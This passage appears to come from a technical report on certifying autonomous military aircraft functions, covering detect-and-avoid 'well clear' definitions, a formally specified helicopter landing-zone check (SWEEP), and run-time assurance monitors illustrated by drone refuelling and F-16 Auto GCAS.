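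A developer applying to one of these authorities should start with the engineering route, because the authorities that have stated a preference want engineering evidence. The licensing proposal is still useful for deciding how broad a clearance to request. For example, a helicopter might first be cleared to choose among open fields in daylight and light winds, with troops kept well away. The developer could then use the records of those flights to argue for a broader clearance.

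## Turning a pilot's task into requirements that can be checked

The engineering route starts with writing down what a pilot would have done, precisely enough for a tester to tell whether the software did it. Much of that work is finished for avoiding other aircraft, because the task is largely defined by distances and times that a standards committee has agreed on. But a pilot choosing where to land a helicopter in an unsurveyed field weighs the ground, the wind, the obstacles and the urgency of the mission together, and may not be able to explain exactly how.

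### Putting numbers on "well clear"

Under 14 CFR 91.113, everyone operating an aircraft must keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft" when the weather allows. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The eCFR's *Right-of-way rules* do not define that phrase as a distance. Pilots judge it by eye, and two good pilots could easily differ by half a mile.

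An engineer can't design a radar around that. RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aviation electronics, therefore gave the phrase a mathematical definition in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems, which use radar and transponder signals in place of a pilot's eyes. Researchers had proposed boundaries by simulating large numbers of encounters and seeing how the risk of collision changed as they moved the boundary. In the definition for en route flight, two aircraft stop being well clear when three things are true at once:

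- They are within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally, or a measure of the time left, $\tau$, is 35 seconds or less.
- If neither turns, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- They are within 450 feet of each other vertically.

The time measure is

$$\tau = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,c},$$

where $r$ is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, $c$ is the rate at which that distance is shrinking and $D$ is 4,000 feet. At long range, $\tau$ is nearly the distance divided by the closing speed. Subtracting $D^2$ makes it reach zero at 4,000 feet rather than at a collision, which catches aircraft that are already close but converging slowly.

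Suppose an uncrewed aircraft flying at 100 knots meets a light aeroplane coming the other way at 150 knots. The aeroplane's track is 3,000 feet to one side and 300 feet lower, so the second and third conditions are true from the start and the outcome depends only on the first.

| Distance apart | $\tau$ | Still well clear? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nautical miles | 56 s | Yes |
| 3 nautical miles | 42 s | Yes |
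| 2.5 nautical miles | 34 s | No |

The two aircraft are no longer well clear of each other about 36 seconds before they pass, even though they would pass 3,000 feet apart. The uncrewed aircraft can prevent this by climbing a little over 150 feet. At 500 feet a minute the climb takes 18 seconds, so it has to begin at least 54 seconds before they pass.

NASA publishes DAIDALUS, software that implements the DO-365 requirements. One configuration alerts the remote pilot 60 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear. In this encounter, that leaves the pilot about 42 seconds to study the display, speak to a controller and send the command. The sensors must already be tracking the aeroplane when the alert is issued, at a range of nearly 7 nautical miles. Engineers can therefore use the definition of well clear to set a minimum radar range and a time limit for the pilot, and test both.

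A developer who wants the FAA's standard approval for a detect-and-avoid system should work from DO-365C, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), with Change 1, dated 13 March 2025. The FAA based two equipment standards, one for detect-and-avoid systems and one for airborne radar, on recent RTCA documents that include Change 1. Both standards took effect on 26 February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2024) had listed a further edition, DO-365D, for the end of 2024, but the FAA did not plan to revise its detect-and-avoid standard to match.

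"Well clear" has more than one official definition. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) covers smaller uncrewed aircraft that encounter crewed ones in lower-risk airspace. PX4's *Detect and Avoid*, a documentation page for an open-source drone autopilot, takes its values of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically from the 2023 edition of that standard. By those values, the two aircraft in the example stay well clear throughout, even if no one acts.

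RTCA's en route boundary also works poorly in some places. Near an airport, aircraft flying a normal circuit can come within 4,000 feet of each other, and a system that raised an alert every time would be useless. A draft of the radar standard, the FAA's *TSO-C212a* (2025), refers to a separate definition for "non-cooperative" aircraft, which don't broadcast their position. When researchers simulated four candidates for that definition, all four were comparably safe, but one with no time term had a better pattern of alerts, so the choice of number depended partly on what pilots could tolerate.

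Parts of the task still have no numerical definition. Section 91.113 requires two pilots approaching "head-on, or nearly so" to turn right, but gives no figure for "nearly so". If the aeroplane in the example is to the right of the uncrewed aircraft, a right turn takes the uncrewed aircraft across the aeroplane's path. The section also gives balloons priority over everything except an aircraft in distress, and gliders priority over powered aircraft, but a plain radar echo doesn't show whether an aircraft is a glider. Developers have to settle these points themselves and get an authority to agree.

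The standards also assume a remote pilot. According to a document listed in GlobalSpec's online standards catalogue, a remote pilot flying under instrument rules coordinates with air traffic control after an alert. A pilot who is out of contact with controllers can decide alone whether to manoeuvre, and the collision-avoidance function is a last resort. DO-365 supplies most of the requirement for a system that avoids traffic by itself, but a developer who removes the remote pilot still has to specify how the software chooses a manoeuvre.

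### Crossing six miles at Cherry Point

The Marine Corps found a way to avoid choosing manoeuvres. Its drone squadron at Cherry Point, North Carolina, trained in restricted airspace about six nautical miles from the air station, with civil airspace in between. *Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Integration in the National Airspace* (Spriesterbach, Bruns and colleagues, 2013) describes what it took to fly an RQ-7B Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, through the civil airspace. The squadron posted pairs of Marines on the ground at one-mile intervals to watch the sky, typically 12 people for one crossing. Otherwise it trucked its equipment to an airfield under the restricted area, a drive of more than two hours.

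The replacement used the air station's existing radar, which covers 40 nautical miles. The designers asked whether any uncontrolled aircraft could reach the Shadow's corridor before the Shadow left it, instead of working out how the Shadow should dodge traffic. The crossing takes four minutes at 90 knots, and the designers set the maximum at 5.2 minutes to allow for the climb and for wind.

The software scores every aircraft that isn't under air traffic control and shows an operator one coloured light. Red means some aircraft could reach the corridor at its present speed, or something in the system has failed. Yellow means an aircraft could reach it by accelerating to 250 knots at 2 knots per second. Green means no aircraft could reach it even with that acceleration.

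A light aircraft flying at 100 knots covers 8.7 nautical miles in 5.2 minutes, or about 20 if it accelerates to 250 knots, as the designers assumed. The light is therefore red when the aircraft is 8 miles from the corridor, yellow at 15 miles and green at 25. Few light aircraft can reach 250 knots, so the yellow rule will often hold the Shadow back unnecessarily, but nobody has to guess what the other pilot intends.

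The Shadow circles in controlled airspace until the light is green. Its commander alone then decides whether to send it. Once in the corridor, the Shadow keeps going even if the light changes, because an aircraft that was too far away at the start shouldn't be able to arrive in time.

The FAA authorised these flights in June 2013. Costello reports that the arrangement also covered a newer drone, the RQ-21A Blackjack. *VMU-2 flies RQ-21A in 'Class D' airspace* (Baird, 2016) reports that the Blackjack first flew in the controlled airspace over the air station on 21 March 2016. NAVAIR's usual office certified the two aircraft, but its systems engineering department certified the see-and-avoid function. Costello suggests that this split could become another path for certifying autonomous functions.

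Costello also calls Cherry Point the only known case, as of May 2018, in which the FAA had let technology take over a task reserved for a pilot on a military drone without extensive extra precautions. That claim is too strong, because the Army had flown a larger drone, the Gray Eagle, under a similar authorisation at El Mirage in California in April 2011. There, a red light meant that the drone had to land as soon as possible, and the software assumed that any aircraft it detected was heading straight for the drone at 250 knots. The technology at Cherry Point also took over only the task of looking for other aircraft, while a person still made the decision.

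Cherry Point is still a good model for writing requirements because it rests on a few assumptions that engineers can check. The radar has to detect every aircraft that matters. Aircraft with an individual transponder code have to be under a controller's direction, because the software doesn't score them. No uncontrolled aircraft can be faster than the designers allowed for. If a glider's echo is too weak for the radar to detect, the light stays green and the calculation is worthless, but engineers know which assumption to check.

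In August 2024, the Navy installed a more ambitious system, Guardian, at the same base for a squadron that trains operators of the much larger MQ-9 Reaper. Guardian tracks aircraft within 200 nautical miles. When a collision is imminent, it suggests turns, climbs and descents to a human operator, who flies the manoeuvre. NAVAIR certified it in 2023. According to NAWCAD's *Navy’s unmanned detect-and-avoidance tech goes operational for the first time* (2024), an article from the Navy's aircraft development centre, the FAA was still evaluating Guardian as a way to satisfy the see-and-avoid rule.

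### How a naval pilot sizes up a landing zone

Navy and Marine crews sometimes have to land H-60 helicopters at unprepared sites, such as an open field beside a road or a gap between buildings. In roughly the 15 years before 2020, several naval crews died attempting such landings. The Navy teaches a check called SWEEP (size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power), and candidates for helicopter aircraft commander practise the task in 17 training events totalling 36 flight hours.

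- Size and slope: from about 200 feet up, the pilot judges whether the helicopter will fit and what is in the way. Some obstacles don't matter, since the downwash will blow a tumbleweed aside, but a tall bush under the fuselage can tip the helicopter over. So can a slope, if one wheel touches first and the aircraft pivots around it.
- Wind: a jet landing at more than 100 knots may tolerate a crosswind of 30 knots or more, whereas a helicopter's limit may be 5 to 10. Wind also shifts near the ground in ways that are hard to foresee from above.
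- Elevation: engines produce less power in thin air, and military helicopters are heavy for their engines.
- Escape route: the pilot picks a way out in case a vehicle or an animal wanders into the zone. If there isn't one, the crew will abandon some low-priority missions.
- Power: the pilot compares the power available that day with the power needed to hover, both close to the ground, where hovering takes less, and higher up.

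Parts of SWEEP are measurements, but telling a tumbleweed from a bush takes experience, and the rule on escape routes depends on how important the mission is. A crew picking up a dying soldier may reasonably accept a landing zone that a crew delivering mail should refuse.

The crew also does more than SWEEP. Under the pocket checklist that Costello quotes, they brief the best heading for the approach, the conditions for abandoning it, and the effects of dust, snow and debris. On the way down, the pilot often can't see the obstacles directly and relies on a crew chief to spot them and call them out.

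### From interviews to a specification

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu set out to turn this task into something a certification official could review. They held several interview sessions with senior naval officers authorized to qualify aircraft commanders, and followed junior pilots through the qualification. From this they concluded that any software choosing a landing zone would have to complete SWEEP correctly every time.

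They then wrote the task as a state machine, a list of the situations the software can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The state machine has five working states and two ways to finish.

| State | What the software does | If the check passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reset | Checks that there is more fuel than the aircraft needs to reach a safe field | Go to B | Return to base |
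| B. Assess | Picks a possible zone and runs SWEEP on it | Go to C | Go to A |
| C. Plan | Builds a route from the start point to a hover over the zone | Go to D | Go to A |
| D. Approach | Flies the route and keeps checking SWEEP | Go to E | Fly the escape route, then go to A |
| E. Descend | Goes from the hover to the ground and keeps checking SWEEP | Safely landed | Fly the escape route, then go to A |

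The software repeats this loop until the aircraft lands or runs low on fuel. An official can read the whole table in a minute and see, for instance, that every path to the ground includes SWEEP.

Next, Costello and Xu used an operational procedure table to check the logic. The table lists nine conditions, such as "winds within limits", and marks each as true, false, not yet known or not applicable at each stage of the task. A specification is consistent if no situation leads to two different outcomes, and complete if every situation leads to an outcome. The rules "proceed if the wind is within limits" and "abort if the slope is too steep" would be inconsistent, because both apply on a steep field in a gentle breeze. Costello and Xu found their table consistent and complete.

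A specification can have both of these useful properties, which programmers often get wrong, and still require the wrong action. In states D and E, the aircraft flies the escape route whenever SWEEP stops being valid, but the escape route is itself part of SWEEP. If another helicopter blocks that route during the approach, SWEEP becomes invalid and the specification requires the aircraft to fly the blocked route.

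The power margin raises a similar problem. If a helicopter loses an engine ten feet above the ground, it no longer has that margin, so the specification has it climb away, even though it has just lost power it needs for the climb. Many pilots would land instead. Costello and Xu could fix both cases by adding a state or two, but the checks for consistency and completeness would not have revealed either problem.

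### What the theorem prover proved

Costello and Xu then translated the specification into the language of the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program that checks every step of a logical proof. They broke a successful landing into ten propositions in three groups. The first group concerns the zone (size, slope and obstructions) and the second the conditions (elevation, wind, power, a route in and a route out). The third requires SWEEP to remain valid down to the hover and then down to the ground. If $P_1$ to $P_{10}$ are the propositions, the landing is valid only if

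$$V = P_1 \land P_2 \land \dots \land P_{10}$$

is true, where $\land$ means "and". One of the lemmas they stated in PVS is that a zone is invalid if its elevation or its wind is out of limits:

$$\lnot P_{\text{elevation}} \lor \lnot P_{\text{wind}} \;\Rightarrow\; \lnot V.$$

This follows from the definition of $V$, since one false item makes a list joined by "and" false. They also tested the model on 11 hypothetical zones. It accepted the one where every item was true and rejected the ten that each had a single fault.

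So the proof establishes very little that a careful reader wouldn't already have seen. Costello and Xu acknowledge that it is not a formal verification of any software, and that a full one would need definitions more explicit than true-or-false values and validation of every underlying assumption. They offer their analysis as a demonstration of what a technical expert might one day receive.

Researchers at NASA's Langley centre have also used PVS for aircraft avoidance, but they put the geometry itself into the logic. Costello describes a conflict-detection algorithm that they derived from proved theorems about two aircraft on curved paths. A theorem like that can rule out mistakes that readers would miss. The landing model instead represents "the slope is adequate" as a single symbol that is either true or false. PVS has no information about what a slope is, so it can't detect a wrong slope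 limit.

A person has to choose those symbols by hand because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, verification tools cannot yet take a written standard directly as input. The tool's guarantee doesn't cover the translation from English into logic, and most of the difficulty in the landing task comes before that translation is finished.

### One field, eight assessments

For programmers, Costello and Xu turned the specification into a flowchart of eight assessments, and a zone either passes (1) or fails (0) each one. There are $2^8 = 256$ possible results, and an approach is allowed only if the zone passes all eight (11111111). The remaining two propositions, about SWEEP staying valid, become continuous checks during the descent.

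The table below applies the limits they chose for an H-60 to an invented stubble field. The helicopter plans to land facing north.

| Assessment | Limit | The field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size | A clear circle 75 feet across | 110 feet between a hedge and a track | 1 |
| 2. Slope | At most 5° nose to tail and 2° side to side | Rises 4° towards the north | 1 |
| 3. Obstructions | None in the circle that would hinder a safe landing | Short stubble | 1 |
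| 4. Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind under 5 | 12 knots from the north | 1 |
| 5. Power | At least 10% to spare | 14% | 1 |
| 6. Elevation | Below 3,000 feet | 900 feet | 1 |
| 7. Route in | A valid route to the hover point | Open from the south | 1 |
| 8. Escape route | A valid way back from the route in | Open to the east | 1 |

The field passes, and the helicopter starts its approach. Then the wind shifts to the west. Facing north, the helicopter now has a 12-knot crosswind, so the result becomes 11101111 and it has to abort. Turning west to face the wind would put it across the slope, with a 4° tilt from side to side, and the result would be 10111111. Facing north-west, it would fail both assessments. No heading works, so rejecting the field is correct.

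The eight assessments, as published, don't mention a heading. A programmer who wrote eight separate routines could let the slope routine assume a landing to the north and the wind routine a landing to the west. Both could then return 1 for a field that breaks a limit whichever way the helicopter faces, and the helicopter would descend into it. Crews avoid this mistake because the heading is on their checklist. A better requirement would make the software choose a heading first and then run every assessment for that heading.

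Other details also need work. Costello and Xu illustrate their method with an empty football field in calm wind, which they say would easily pass SWEEP. Read literally, their wind limit would reject it because it requires 2 knots of headwind. They also give the required circle as one and a half rotor widths, or 75 feet, but the H-60's rotor is nearly 54 feet across, so one and a half widths is about 80 feet. These slips don't affect the paper's argument, but in a real programme the software would enforce whichever figure was in the specification, and the PVS proof would succeed with either.

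The football field shows what the aircraft would be free to decide. Goalposts rule out the ends, but many spots between the 15-yard lines satisfy all eight assessments, and officials would clear the aircraft to land on any of them.

Five of the assessments have numbers. The other three rely on the words "valid" and "hinder", and the third reintroduces the pilot's judgement about tumbleweeds and bushes without explaining it. Costello and Xu acknowledge that their assumptions still contain judgement calls. They argue that existing technology can make the assessments, using laser scanners and cameras to examine the ground, a comparison of the helicopter's drift with its control inputs to estimate the wind, and engine monitoring to estimate the power.

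The proof does not cover whether those sensors report the zone correctly, and small error rates matter. Suppose one zone in 20 contains a wire and the scanner misses 2% of wires. Out of 10,000 zones that are otherwise good, 500 have a wire and the scanner misses 10 of them. The software follows the protocol exactly when it approves those 10 along with the 9,500 clear ones, yet about one approved zone in 950 has a wire across it.

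SWEEP also leaves things out. None of the eight assessments covers whether the ground is firm enough to hold a helicopter, or whether the downwash will raise a dust cloud that blocks the sensors' view just before touchdown. Dust is on the crew's checklist, and a pilot would probably think about soft ground without one, but the software won't check for either unless somebody adds an assessment.

The protocol always requires an escape route, which makes it more cautious than a pilot commanding an urgent mission, who may decide to do without one. This caution is acceptable for a flight clearance because refusing a landing seldom endangers the aircraft, but it may not be acceptable to the people waiting on the ground. An authority that wanted to give the software more latitude would have to specify how much extra risk each kind of mission justifies.

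### What four commanders agreed to

Costello and Xu took the finished protocol to four naval commanders, each with the authority to decide when a pilot qualifies as an aircraft commander. All four agreed that the assessments would be enough to qualify the software to land safely in an unprepared zone, if the assumptions were valid.

This evidence is stronger than it may look, because these officers can judge better than a logician or an aircraft engineer whether SWEEP is the right list. Costello and Xu recommend involving such officers early as an extra precaution.

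Still, this evidence is thin. The four commanders had helped develop the requirements, so they were largely being asked whether Costello and Xu had understood them. Even if they had been a random sample, four out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with only about half of all such commanders agreeing, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$. They also approved a document, whereas they normally qualify a pilot they have watched at work. Their approval depended mostly on the condition that the assumptions hold, and these include accurate sensors, correct limits and the ability to tell a threatening obstacle from a harmless one, so a commander could accept the requirements on paper and still refuse to put troops under the helicopter.

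Costello and Xu submitted the work to the Navy's flight clearance officials to consider for the next revision of the airworthiness process. Before relying on it, those officials could run a much harder but inexpensive test. They could show a few dozen commanders who had no part in the work photographs and measurements of a hundred real landing zones, including awkward ones, and ask which they would accept. If the commanders reject a zone that the protocol approves, the requirements are probably missing something. If the commanders disagree with each other, pilots may not share a single judgement that can be written down, and an official will have to choose which one to use.

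## Setting limits on the system and enforcing them in flight

Finished software may not follow even a good specification, especially if it includes a neural network whose response to an unfamiliar image nobody can predict. An authority could still clear the aircraft if a second program, small and simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, stops the network from doing serious damage. The developer defines a clearance envelope, and the second program takes control from the network before the aircraft leaves that envelope.

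Costello describes this as demonstrating what an autonomous system will not do, which is usually much easier than demonstrating what it will do. To show that a receiver aircraft never gets too close to a tanker, engineers have to understand distances, speeds and how quickly the aircraft can slow down, but they don't have to explain how the network recognises a refuelling hose.

### What belongs in a clearance envelope

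A pilot reads the limits in an ordinary flight clearance and obeys them. A clearance envelope limits only the conditions in which the software may make its own choices. The aircraft can still fly outside the envelope, but only in ways that engineers fixed beforehand. For example, an uncrewed helicopter might be free to choose its own landing site in winds below 15 knots but have to go to a surveyed helipad in stronger winds.

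The limits can cover position, speed, weather, fuel or the condition of the sensors, but the aircraft must be able to measure each of these in time to act. Measuring wind is feasible. Enforcing a limit such as "no people nearby" is much harder, because the monitoring software would have to recognise people, including someone lying in long grass. The developer could instead have a person check the site before launch, but the aircraft would not detect anyone who walked onto it later.

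The predetermined response matters as much as the limit. A "return to base" response fails if the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to get there. The envelope can therefore include only conditions in which the response works, which may be a much smaller region than where the decision software performs well.

### The parts of a run-time assurance system

Run-time assurance is the usual way to enforce an envelope, and ASTM F3269 is the main standard for it. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active. It replaced the 2017 edition, which the 2021 summit used. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including FAA and Boeing staff, explained the reasoning behind the revision while it was under way.

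The standard divides the system into five parts. The refuelling examples in this table are illustrations, not ASTM's own.

| Part | What it does | When refuelling from a tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Produces the output that the aircraft normally uses | A vision network estimates where the end of the hose is |
| Input manager | Rejects invalid data and checks that measurements agree | Rejects a satellite position that jumps 20 metres between readings |
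| Safety monitor | Compares behaviour with the limits and selects the source of commands | Checks the distance to the tanker, and whether the hose could really be where the network puts it |
| Switch | Passes on output from exactly one source at a time | Connects either the normal steering or the backup |
| Recovery function (the backup) | Supplies known commands that keep the aircraft safe | Slows the aircraft and backs it away |

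A complex function is anything that has not been through accepted aviation design checks. This includes neural networks, but also ordinary car parts whose manufacturers won't release the source code. ASTM mentions car parts because some have long service records that would otherwise not count under aviation rules.

The input manager checks its inputs in two ways. It rejects impossible values, so it would reject a compass heading of 4,000 degrees. It also compares independent measurements using knowledge of how the aircraft moves, so it could reject a steady heading of north while the gyroscopes measure a turn.

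Everything except the complex function must meet the software standard that the safety assessment requires. Costello and Adams argue that engineers can use existing methods for the monitor because it is deterministic. But a frozen neural network is also deterministic. The monitor's simplicity is more useful, because it lets engineers predict how the monitor will behave.

Run-time assurance should reduce the recertification that a new version of the network needs, if the parts around it stay the same. But ASTM tells designers not to use it as a substitute for designing the complex function properly.

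Costello calls one early proposal for enforcing limits in flight "basically a band aid" for the lack of ways to verify autonomous software. The criticism is fair, but an authority that can't verify a network directly needs some other protection. Much of the research Costello surveys was done only in simulation, though some included flights on a NASA test aircraft and on quadcopters.

### When the monitor has to step in

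The monitor has to predict whether the aircraft will reach a limit. Acting only at the limit is usually too late, because the aircraft needs time and space to recover.

Suppose that it makes a fresh check several times a second. Let $x$ be the aircraft's present state, meaning its position, speed and so on, and let $u$ be the command that the complex function wants to send. Let $F(x,u)$ be the set of all the states the aircraft could be in at the next check if the switch passes that command, allowing for gusts and measurement errors. Finally, let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, those from which the backup could take over and keep the aircraft within safe limits from then on. The switch should pass the command only if

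$$F(x,u) \subseteq R.$$

The backup must still be able to keep the aircraft safe, whichever state the command might lead to. If it can't, it takes over at once.

An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state stays safe because the switch passes a command only if the aircraft will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise, the switch blocks the command and the backup takes over from the present state, which is recoverable. This holds however the complex function picks its commands, even if it picks them at random.

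It does depend on engineers establishing that the monitor's data match the aircraft's real state, that $F$ includes everything the aircraft might do before the next check, and that the backup performs as well as assumed in defining $R$.

ASTM puts the same idea into practice with two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, called the "predefined bounds". The backup takes over at the inner limit, the trigger threshold. Reaching this threshold is normal, and the complex function can regain control once its behaviour is acceptable again. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the run-time assurance has failed. The space between the two limits has to allow for the whole recovery, including the time to detect the problem and to select, start and switch to a backup.

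ASTM also warns about "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the complex function and the backup. One way to prevent it is to return control to the complex function only after the aircraft has moved well inside the threshold.

The protection exists only where both a monitor and a backup work. ASTM defines this coverage as

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big),$$

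where $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of conditions in which engineers can vouch for backup $i$, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set in which they can vouch for monitor $j$. The designer has to make sure that the system operates only inside this overlap, which may consist of separate pieces. For instance, a helicopter might have coverage in two valleys but not over the ridge between them, where satellite reception is poor. It could then choose its own landing sites in either valley but would have to cross the ridge on a fixed route.

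Read literally, the formula overstates coverage. If one monitor detects excessive speed and one backup recovers from flying too low, the formula counts any place where both work as covered, even though nothing there would detect that the aircraft was too low. A careful designer would calculate coverage separately for each hazard.

### The summit's refuelling aircraft

The June 2021 summit applied run-time assurance to its refuelling example, in which an uncrewed receiver pushes its probe into a tanker's drogue. Costello and Adams describe the following sequence:

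1. Conventional software uses satellite navigation to fly the receiver to the pre-contact position, 5 to 20 feet directly behind the drogue.
2. A camera and neural network then locate the drogue, and conventional software steers the probe towards the position they supply.
3. After contact, the receiver returns to satellite navigation and pushes the drogue about 10 feet forward, which allows fuel to flow.
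4. When it has its fuel, the receiver brings the drogue back to the contact point, backs out to the pre-contact position and continues its mission.

Throughout, a deterministic monitor enforces two boundaries. The receiver must never enter the keep-out zone around the tanker. The other boundary encloses the "corridor of autonomy", a volume behind the tanker that contains the drogue's normal positions before and during refuelling, with some room for movement. The receiver may behave autonomously only if it will stay inside the corridor. It may attempt contact only if the drogue is also inside, so if turbulence swings the drogue out, the receiver has to wait, even if the network can locate the drogue perfectly.

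Participants at the summit agreed that establishing this corridor was the key to a permanent clearance. The corridor is the clearance envelope for the task. Its dimensions are relative to the tanker, so the monitor can enforce it without any information about how the network processes images.

However, the network in this example only measures a position. It doesn't judge whether the air is too rough, whether the hose looks damaged or whether the aircraft should abandon the refuelling and return to base, and those judgements are what make refuelling a pilot's task. The example is a good test of how to certify a machine-learned sensor, but it leaves most of the problem of certifying judgement unsolved.

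### How much room the receiver needs

The summit didn't set dimensions for the corridor, but a simple calculation shows what they depend on. If the receiver closes at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to respond, slows down at a rate $a$ and has a position error of up to $e$, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e.$$

Take a closing speed of 3 m/s, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 1 m/s². The receiver needs $3 \times 0.5 + 3^2/(2 \times 1) = 6$ metres, plus the sensor error. With an error of up to one metre, the results are:

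| Closing speed | Stopping distance | With sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 2 m |
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 4 m |
| 3 m/s | 6 m | 7 m |

Suppose the receiver is closing at 3 m/s, the monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the front of the corridor is 7.2 metres ahead. The receiver can still stop in time, but at the next check it will be only 6.9 metres away and may not be able to, so the monitor has to block the command now.

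Suppose the front of the corridor is 5 metres beyond the point where the probe meets the drogue. That leaves about 3 metres for pushing the drogue forward and a 2-metre margin. At 3 m/s, the monitor would stop every approach about 2 metres short of the drogue, and the receiver would never refuel, however good its network was. At 2 m/s, it could make contact with a metre to spare. The authority's choice of corridor length therefore also limits the speed at contact to about 2.4 m/s. A longer corridor would allow a faster approach but bring the receiver closer to the tanker.

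Tight limits also cause needless aborts because measurements fluctuate. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 600 checks during a one-minute approach. If each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 6% of good approaches will end in an abort. Each abort uses fuel and adds another manoeuvre close to a tanker. ASTM asks designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms, so that an authority can weigh the drawbacks of aborts against the protection the limits provide.

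It is reasonable to recalculate the stopping distance as the speed changes, which ASTM allows, but much harder to justify reducing the allowance for unforeseen conditions when the air is calm. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) argues against a similar scheme from self-driving cars on the grounds that aviation's safety margins are partly there for conditions that nobody foresaw. Those conditions can occur on a day that the software has classified as low-risk.

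### When the monitor has the wrong information

Suppose the satellite system places the receiver 5 metres behind its true position. At 3 m/s, the monitor acts when it calculates that 7 metres remain, but only 2 do. The receiver crosses the limit at about 2.8 m/s, even though the monitor worked as designed. MCAS on the 737 MAX failed in the same way, by acting on wrong sensor data.

Costello and Adams want the monitor to be independent of the neural network, but they don't specify where the monitor gets its position. If it uses the same satellite signal that guides the receiver, one error could affect both. A laser rangefinder could provide a second measurement. If the two measurements differed, the receiver could back straight out without working out which was wrong. There would be more aborts, since either instrument could cause one.

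Detecting errors in the network itself is harder. Fenn and colleagues note that many detectors for unfamiliar images are also machine-learned, so the developer may have to certify a second network to trust the first. Images that look normal but still fool the network are a worse problem, because nobody can specify a check in advance for a failure they didn't anticipate. Fenn and colleagues also note that, under current practice, the software standard for the complex function can be relaxed only if the monitor detects all of that function's failures in all operating conditions. They doubt that this is feasible for a neural network.

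This objection is weaker for the tanker's safety than for the rest of the task. The monitor only has to detect mistakes that would take the receiver out of the corridor, and it can do that by measuring distance. If the network mistakes a shadow for the drogue, the probe may miss the drogue or damage the hose, but the receiver should still stay clear of the tanker.

For a helicopter landing in a field, the objection is much stronger. If the network misses a wire, the monitor can prevent the accident only by finding the wire itself, which the network has just failed to do. A monitor using the same scanner would probably miss it too. A separate scanner might help, but Fenn and colleagues cite an argument that the main system will surely have better sensors than its monitor. Run-time assurance works best where recognising danger is much easier than doing the task.

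### Taking control from an F-16 pilot

Since late 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s to take control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. ASTM uses this kind of system as its first worked example of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the "unassured function". According to a footnote, a pilot's licence doesn't fully address the ways human performance can fail.

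In the Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Then the jet rolled upright, pulled into a 5 g climb and levelled off.

The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it also uses data on the aircraft's performance and acts only at the last instant. In the earlier notation, $R$ contains the states from which a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull would still clear the ground.

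A rough calculation shows how late the recovery can begin. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees at 200 m/s loses about 210 metres if it takes 1.5 seconds to respond and roll upright. It then pulls 5 g, of which gravity cancels about 1 g, so it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,020 metres and loses another 300 metres before it is level. The recovery therefore has to begin at least 510 metres above the ground, plus a margin. If it began at 1,000 metres, it would interrupt the pilot about 3.5 seconds earlier, perhaps in the middle of a sound attack.

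The designers therefore gave the system three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, release weapons, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose comes last because nearly all flights would end safely without it. A system that sometimes endangered those flights could lose more aircraft than it saved, and pilots would have a good reason to switch off one that kept interrupting them.

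*Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design*, a web article, argues that an automatic safety system shouldn't ask permission to act, because whatever caused the danger is probably still affecting the pilot, who may be disoriented, unconscious or too busy to press another button. The article acknowledges that acting without permission takes some authority away from the pilot in command. According to Shapiro, Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to recover, while Lockheed Martin emphasises that it needs no action from the pilot. These accounts are compatible if the prompt is a warning rather than a request for permission. Lockheed Martin adds that the pilot can override the system.

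### What the record of Auto GCAS supports

In the latest count, reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, which matches the figures on the company's own page. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Shapiro reported around 2016 that the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, a figure it has already passed. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornets and on the Growler, an electronic-warfare jet.

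This is the best evidence that a military authority will let software take control without first getting the pilot's permission. But a count of aircraft saved leaves out unnecessary recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The flight tests usefully supplement that count. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights by the autumn of 2010, with no failures. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about one in 560.

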